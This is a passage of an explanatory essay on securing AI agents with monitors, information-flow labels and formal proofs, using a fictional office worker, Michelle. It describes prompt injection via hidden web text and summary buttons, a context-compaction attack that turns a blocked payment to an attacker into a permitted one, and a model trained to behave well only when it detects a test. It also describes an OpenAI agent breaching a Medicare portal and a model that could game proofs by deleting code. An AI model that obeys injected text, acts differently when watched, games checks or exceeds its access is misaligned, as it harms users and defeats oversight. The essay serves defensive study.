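This is the integrity form of noninterference, limited to changes that should make no difference. Those changes are hard to identify. For example, self-praise doesn't alter a paper's merit but a new experiment does, and telling these two kinds of change apart in general requires the judgement that the agent was supposed to provide. Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL, DRIFT and Progent do not enforce judgement integrity, because their guarantees concern tool calls.

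Text hidden in a web page can sway an agent more when it states a claim than when it gives a command. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested both. In one setting, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's claim 18.2% of the time when the hidden text stated it as a fact and 2.3% when the text was an instruction. In the other settings and with two other models, both rates were at or near zero. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites a study in which a single polluted page shifted up to 27% of product recommendations to a product that didn't exist. Fact-checking would catch an invented product, but not the method described in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), which steers an agent with a claim that is visible and true.

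Companies already use such methods. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts instruct an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A monitor can block part of this attack, because writing to the assistant's memory is an event that a rule can forbid. It can't stop a page from biasing the summary the assistant is currently writing.

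Whether the firm's caps still apply depends on how the user acts on the false text. They apply if Michelle reads a false summary and tells the assistant to pay Harbour Print, but not if she pays through her bank's website.

### Can tests reveal what a model is after?

If tests could establish that a model has good aims, the harm it could do with permitted actions would matter less. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on such tests. Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that a model with norms θ takes action a after history h, given a cue z about whether someone is testing it. Suppose that π_θ and π_θ′ are the same for every history and cue in the test but differ elsewhere. The probability of any test record is a product of the model's action probabilities and the probabilities of the evaluator's choices, averaged over the cues. It is therefore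 the same for both models, and no way of scoring the test can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, which is most of what it concludes. Santos-Grueiro illustrates how one could exist with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the safe route in testing, but only half the time in deployment. The first agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. The second avoids it only when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

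Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt indicated a test and "comply" when it indicated deployment. With the exact prompts from training, the model chose the intended label every time, even for new user requests. With reworded system prompts, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in two-thirds it produced neither label. Rewording the prompts would therefore have exposed this model's behaviour. The experiment shows that someone can build such a model, but it does not show that models become like this by themselves.

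A further result limits how much an agent's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the information that the agent's input gives about which of the two it is in, and let V be the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action. Then:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

If the agent's input gives no such information, V is zero. But if I is 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit, the bound still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble real work is therefore worthwhile, but a small remaining cue can matter a lot.

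### When the harm is out of reach

The usual reply is that nobody needs to know an agent's intentions if it can't cause the harm. Moon and Varshney list failures that require an agent to act through its interface with the outside world, such as copying out a model's weights, making irreversible payments, destroying files and tampering with monitoring software. If every effect passes through a verified interface that forbids these actions, even a hostile model can't carry them out.

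This reply works best for effects that no legitimate task needs. Michelle's assistant never has to edit the monitor's rules, so forbidding it costs her nothing. Payments are harder, because the same action can be either the task or the crime. If P is the set of runs that the policy permits, then whatever anyone intends:

loss ≤ the largest loss of any run in P

The firm can lower this maximum by permitting less, but that also blocks some legitimate payments. If unchecked suppliers can receive at most £500 in total, the Harbour Print fraudster gets no more than that, but Michelle has to pay an honest printer's £4,800 invoice herself. The firm could instead hold each large first payment for two days. The verifier still wouldn't check what the payment was for, but someone would have time to notice that no leaflets had been ordered.

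The reply fails where the permitted output can itself be harmful. A summariser must be able to show Michelle text, which may be false, and a programming agent must be able to change code, which it may make worse.

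## What if the model of the world is incomplete?

A monitor that blocks a forbidden email has to recognise that the computer is about to send one. The proof that the monitor works relies on a description of the computer, its data and its possible effects. If that description is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the assistant can do things that its users thought the proof ruled out.

### Where a proved system can still fail

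The description can be wrong in four places, and a different person can repair each.

| What goes wrong | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect bypasses the modelled interface | A coding assistant may not make web requests, but a test it runs looks up the name `key-4471.attacker.example`, which contains a secret key | Whoever lists the routes out of the computer |
| The policy omits something its authors cared about | A coding assistant may edit only the project folder, but the folder contains a build script that the firm's server later runs with its own passwords | Whoever writes the policy |
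| The record of the world's state is wrong | An email assistant may write only to staff, but the staff directory still lists the private address of Ben, who left last week | Whoever maintains the directory |
| The software or hardware below has a fault | A coding assistant opens an attacker's archive with a proved program, but the code that supports the program has a memory bug | Whoever maintains the supporting code |

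The name lookup leaks the key because a computer finds a website by asking a name server for its numerical address, and lookups for names ending in `attacker.example` eventually reach a server the attacker runs. A monitor that checks only web requests does not register these lookups. If the model included lookups and the policy allowed them, the leak would count as an omission in the policy.

As with the missing frame conditions and the always-empty list in one PocketFlow specification, the rule in the build script example holds but doesn't protect what it was meant to protect. Specialists make mistakes in specifications too. Symbolic Software (2026), which is critical of the developers of libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, reports three bugs in the library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and one was in a correctness proof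 that the documentation described as complete.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a real case of such a memory bug, found by testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The bug was a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. It was in the Lean runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program, so the proof about zlib didn't cover it. Tether's policy engine and the LLMbda interpreter are also Lean programs, so faults in the runtime could affect them too.

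Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, which limits the damage from a bug in a layer beneath the one the proof covers. Engineers audit the usual sandboxes but haven't formally verified them. The sandbox also doesn't protect against a bad policy or a wrong record, because the harmful action then looks permitted at every level.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

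The information-flow theorems assume that data enter the system with the right labels. Suppose Michelle copies a paragraph from a supplier's web page into the chat and adds "Can you deal with this?" The paragraph contains a request to email her current price list to an outside address. FIDES treats everything in her message as trusted, so its rule about trust allows the email. Its rule about readers may still block the email, but only if the price list's label excludes the supplier.

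Narisetty and colleagues think that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned. They add that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label them. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer, because a forgotten label would then block some of Michelle's tasks and she would notice.

The software could also record which parts of a message Michelle typed and which she pasted, and label the pasted parts as untrusted. She would then have to confirm some requests that include her own pasted notes. This wouldn't help if a caller dictated the supplier's paragraph and she typed it herself.

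One label per message is often too coarse as well. An email contains an address that the mail server may have checked, a display name that the sender chose, and perhaps a quotation from a third person, so someone has to choose a label for each part. Messages from another agent raise the same problem, because that agent may be passing on text it read elsewhere.

### A summary in the user's place

Labels can also disappear while the agent works. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how compaction can defeat monitors such as Progent, which derive their policy from the user's request.

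In their example, a user asks a banking agent how much he spent in March:

1. The agent reads the list of transactions, one of which contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent refuses because the user's question doesn't require a payment.
2. The conversation becomes too long. The summary records the blocked payment as unfinished work.
3. The software puts the summary into the conversation as a message from the user. At the next request, Progent derives a new policy from it, which permits exactly one payment, to the attacker's account.

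Progent then enforces this policy correctly, but the record of who said what is wrong. Fei and colleagues logged 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and each one put the summary where such a monitor looks for the user's request.

Progent's own software writes one policy per session, but the researchers had changed it to write a new one for every request. They did this because, in sessions with two tasks, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases under the original policy and in 41 of 60 under a new one.

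The failure occurs because the software presents summaries as user messages. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when summaries were presented this way, and in none of 28 when the same text was presented as the result of a tool call. In a larger test, where a small model wrote the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases afterwards, compared with 33 with no defence.

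Better models tend to mark injected instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but they are much less likely to mark false data. In a test by Fei and colleagues, a user said which account the rent should go to, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as plain fact. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, the policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the policy and 59% when another did. A policy derived from the user's own words never allowed this.

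Leaving the account number out of the summary isn't enough to block the attacker's payment. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the number, 78 still allowed the payment, usually because they didn't restrict the recipient. In a further test of such policies, the agent reread the planted text and made the payment in 26 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on every monitor that sees only text, without a record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the monitor allows a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged notice. Let D be the statistical distance between the texts the monitor reads in the two cases. Then:

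p_L − p_A ≤ D

The monitor's chance of approving a payment depends only on the text, so its average approval rates for genuine and forged notices can differ by at most D, the difference between the two collections of texts. If D is 0.1, a monitor that allows 95% of genuine notices must allow at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker copies the style of genuine notices perfectly, D is zero and the monitor allows both at the same rate.

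Their remedy gives the monitor different input from the agent. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a cryptographic tag that nobody can forge without the key. At compaction, it copies all the user's messages word for word and signs the ordered list. The monitor derives its policy from this list only, while the agent reads the summary. Signing the order stops an attacker from replaying an old request, and a count of the messages stops the attacker from removing one, such as "don't pay after all". If any check fails, the monitor permits nothing.

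An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't shape the policy. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs with this design, nor did any of the eight attacks that the researchers adapted to it.

The design can't correct a label that is wrong from the start. For example, text that the user pastes counts as the user's, even if someone else wrote it. The design also doesn't help when the user lets a document supply a value, as in "pay the account in the landlord's notice". In that case, the limit on text-only monitors still applies unless the software can authenticate the notice's source.

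Files that outlast a conversation carry the same risk. Some coding agents load a project's instruction file as a user message at the start of each session. If the agent can edit this file, any instruction an attacker gets into it will have the user's authority in later sessions. Permissions the user really gave can also last too long. Suppose Michelle allows her assistant to email a supplier "just for today", and the summary records only that she allowed it. The tagged copy preserves her exact words, but the permission ends on time only if the policy includes the date.

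### Changes between the check and the action

A record can become outdated just after the monitor reads it. Suppose the assistant asks to open `/seed/plan.docx`, and the monitor confirms that the file is in the permitted folder. If another program replaces the file with a shortcut to `/payroll/2026.csv` before the framework opens it, the framework will open the payroll file instead.

In the notation for boundary-enforceable properties, the monitor checked the condition Π in state s, but the action ran in a different state. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The PocketFlow proof can't rule it out, because its model leaves out concurrency.

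For files, the usual repair is to open the file first, check its location, and then read from the open file. Pointing the name at a different file after that has no effect. A similar repair works for approvals. If Michelle approves "pay the invoice in `harbour.pdf`", someone can change the file after she has read it. This can be prevented by having her approve the account number and the amount, so that a file with either one changed no longer matches what she approved.

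Data on other people's computers are harder to keep from changing after the monitor has checked them. The monitor may confirm that every member of a mailing list is a colleague, but the mail server looks up the members only when it delivers the message. Someone may have added an outsider by then. The monitor can avoid this by replacing the list with the individual addresses it checked, but it can't prevent a colleague from losing the right to read a document one second after the check. Such changes accumulate the longer an agent works, so a permission granted on Monday should still be valid on Thursday only if someone intended it to last that long.

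### Guaranteed safe AI

All these repairs concern the computer and its records. The most ambitious proposal goes further and tries to model what an AI system's actions cause in the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, describes three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
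- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may give a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. If W is the set of world models that the designers consider possible, one form of the guarantee is:

for every w ∈ W, the probability under w that the specification holds is at least 1 − ε

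A delivery robot, for example, might be required to stop before hitting a person who steps out 3 metres ahead. Its designers assume that it travels at no more than 2 metres per second and that its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so the robot stops within 2 metres. The proof covers any road where the braking assumption holds. On ice, the deceleration might be only 0.5 metres per second every second, and the robot would need 4 metres to stop from top speed.

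A guarantee that Michelle's assistant sends no mail to outsiders requires only a model of the computer, but a guarantee that nobody at the firm loses money because of a summary would require a model of how her colleagues read and react to summaries.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof establishes facts about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. For example, to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order can't make anything harmful to people, a verifier would need to know what every sequence does in a human body. Even with complete rules, it would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of the person's body.

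Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, since an AI able to model the world that well might already be dangerous. Anyone can check a proof on a computer, but someone has to inspect the actual machine to find out whether it matches the description, and may have to repeat the inspection a month later.

Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It only has to cover one system's task, and it can be cautious, allowing more behaviour than the real world does. The robot's designers don't need a theory of friction if they assume the worst brakes they would accept. The DNA machine could make only sequences from an approved list, so nobody has to predict the effects of the others. Engineers can also design a system to make proofs easier, and the software can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they differ.

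These replies work when a cautious assumption sacrifices little. An approved list of sequences would stop much legitimate research, and someone would still have to establish that the listed sequences are harmless. The fallback needs a warning, which comes too late if the robot first brakes hard on ice to avoid a pedestrian. When harm depends on what people believe or decide, a verifier whose model allows every possible reaction would reject almost any message. Dickson's objections therefore seem right about the broad promise to prove that an AI system won't harm the world, but they don't undermine narrower guarantees for well-understood machines.

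Most of what researchers have built since 2024 concerns software. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the labour of writing specifications and proofs by hand as a bottleneck, and Moon and Varshney present their AI-written proofs as an answer to it. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *Software Verification in Lean* that in April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced Signal Shot, a challenge to verify software of the messaging service Signal.

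Slides by the Beneficial AI Foundation show what such a proof involves. One function from a cryptographic library handles a large number as five 64-bit numbers, in a form optimised for speed. A theorem in Lean states that for every input x, the output r(x) represents the same number up to multiples of a fixed prime p:

value(r(x)) ≡ value(x) (mod p)

Here the verifier has the complete rules that Dickson finds missing elsewhere, because people defined the programming language and the arithmetic.

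### Proofs for 123 libraries

An agent's monitor depends on a lot of ordinary software, such as the libraries that unpack archives and read documents. Proving this software correct used to take too much work to be practical. Verifying the seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

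The project started from existing tests. In fuzzing, a tester runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and waits for a crash. A small program called a harness passes each input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned harnesses into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
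2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. It states that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes without crashing.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, a proof checker, which accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

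A model could cheat in the last step by deleting whatever might crash, so the researchers penalised repairs and logged them all for review. A firm still running the unrepaired version doesn't have the guarantee.

The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. For the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude went beyond crashes and proved that the code follows the published standard. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

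Rocq checks those lines, so nobody has to read them. People still have to trust the harness, the theorem it produces, the descriptions of the processor and Linux, Rocq, and the computer it runs on.

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object mainly to the harnesses. A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the proof covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its reading function should never copy more than the bytes that remain, but by mistake it compares the request with the total length. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long:

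- The first request is for 40 bytes. This is less than 64, so the function copies 40.
- The second request is also for 40 bytes. Only 24 remain, but 40 is still less than 64, so the function copies 40 again and reads 16 bytes beyond the end.

The harness opens the data, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining length equals the total length, so the bug has no effect and the proof succeeds. An assistant that uses the library to read a long attachment in pieces would trigger the bug.

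Lim and colleagues have AI agents work out from the code and documentation which sequences of function calls are legal, and build a harness that can perform any of them. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. The harness has to exclude illegal sequences because calling the functions in random order would soon make it read from data it had already closed, and the crash would be the harness's fault. They published harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, because these proofs are harder. The prover has to deal with sequences of any length and with any state the library keeps between calls.

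### Signal's library

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released proofs of properties more demanding than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs of security properties for the compiled form of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. One property, forward secrecy, means that somebody who steals a key today can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that later messages become private again after a temporary break-in. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange.

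AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind as saying that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents marked one per cent of the code for a second look. The work took four weeks.

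To test whether the method can tell secure from insecure code, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the library. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the system proved both versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications can rule out insecure code, at least code with those bugs.

According to the same article, the proofs do not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use on several devices, or leaks through timing or power consumption. They also assume that the underlying cryptographic methods are sound. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a test program for two-person conversations, not the whole library.

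For an agent, work of this kind makes the software below the monitor more reliable, but it can't fix flaws in the policy. If Michelle's assistant used Signal to send her mailbox to a fraudster, the verified library would still deliver the message securely.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

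The simplest policy that would have prevented the breach is a short list of computers the agent may contact, enforced by a monitor outside the agent. The monitor blocks contact with any computer not on the list, so nobody would have had to think of Medicare beforehand. Whoever ran the agent, presumably OpenAI, would have had to write the list before the task started and prevent the agent from changing it.

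Such a list is no use if the agent's task is to search the open web. In that case, OpenAI could have forbidden certain kinds of request, such as sending data to a site or logging in with a password that OpenAI hadn't issued for the task. Whether this would have been enough depends on how the agent got in. Suppose a portal shows a patient's record at a web address ending in `record=1001` and doesn't check who is requesting it. A request for `record=1002` looks like any other request for a page, so the monitor would allow it.

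Everyone wanted the agent to follow the rule "never open data without authorisation", but a monitor on the agent's side can't evaluate it because the portal's operator decides who is authorised. In the example with the patient's record, the rule that works is to check each request against the requester's permissions, and only the operator could write it. This rule would also stop a human intruder. A proof about OpenAI's agent could only assume that the operator's system enforces it.

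No rule about tool calls would have helped the government find out sooner. That would take a law or contract requiring the company to report breaches.
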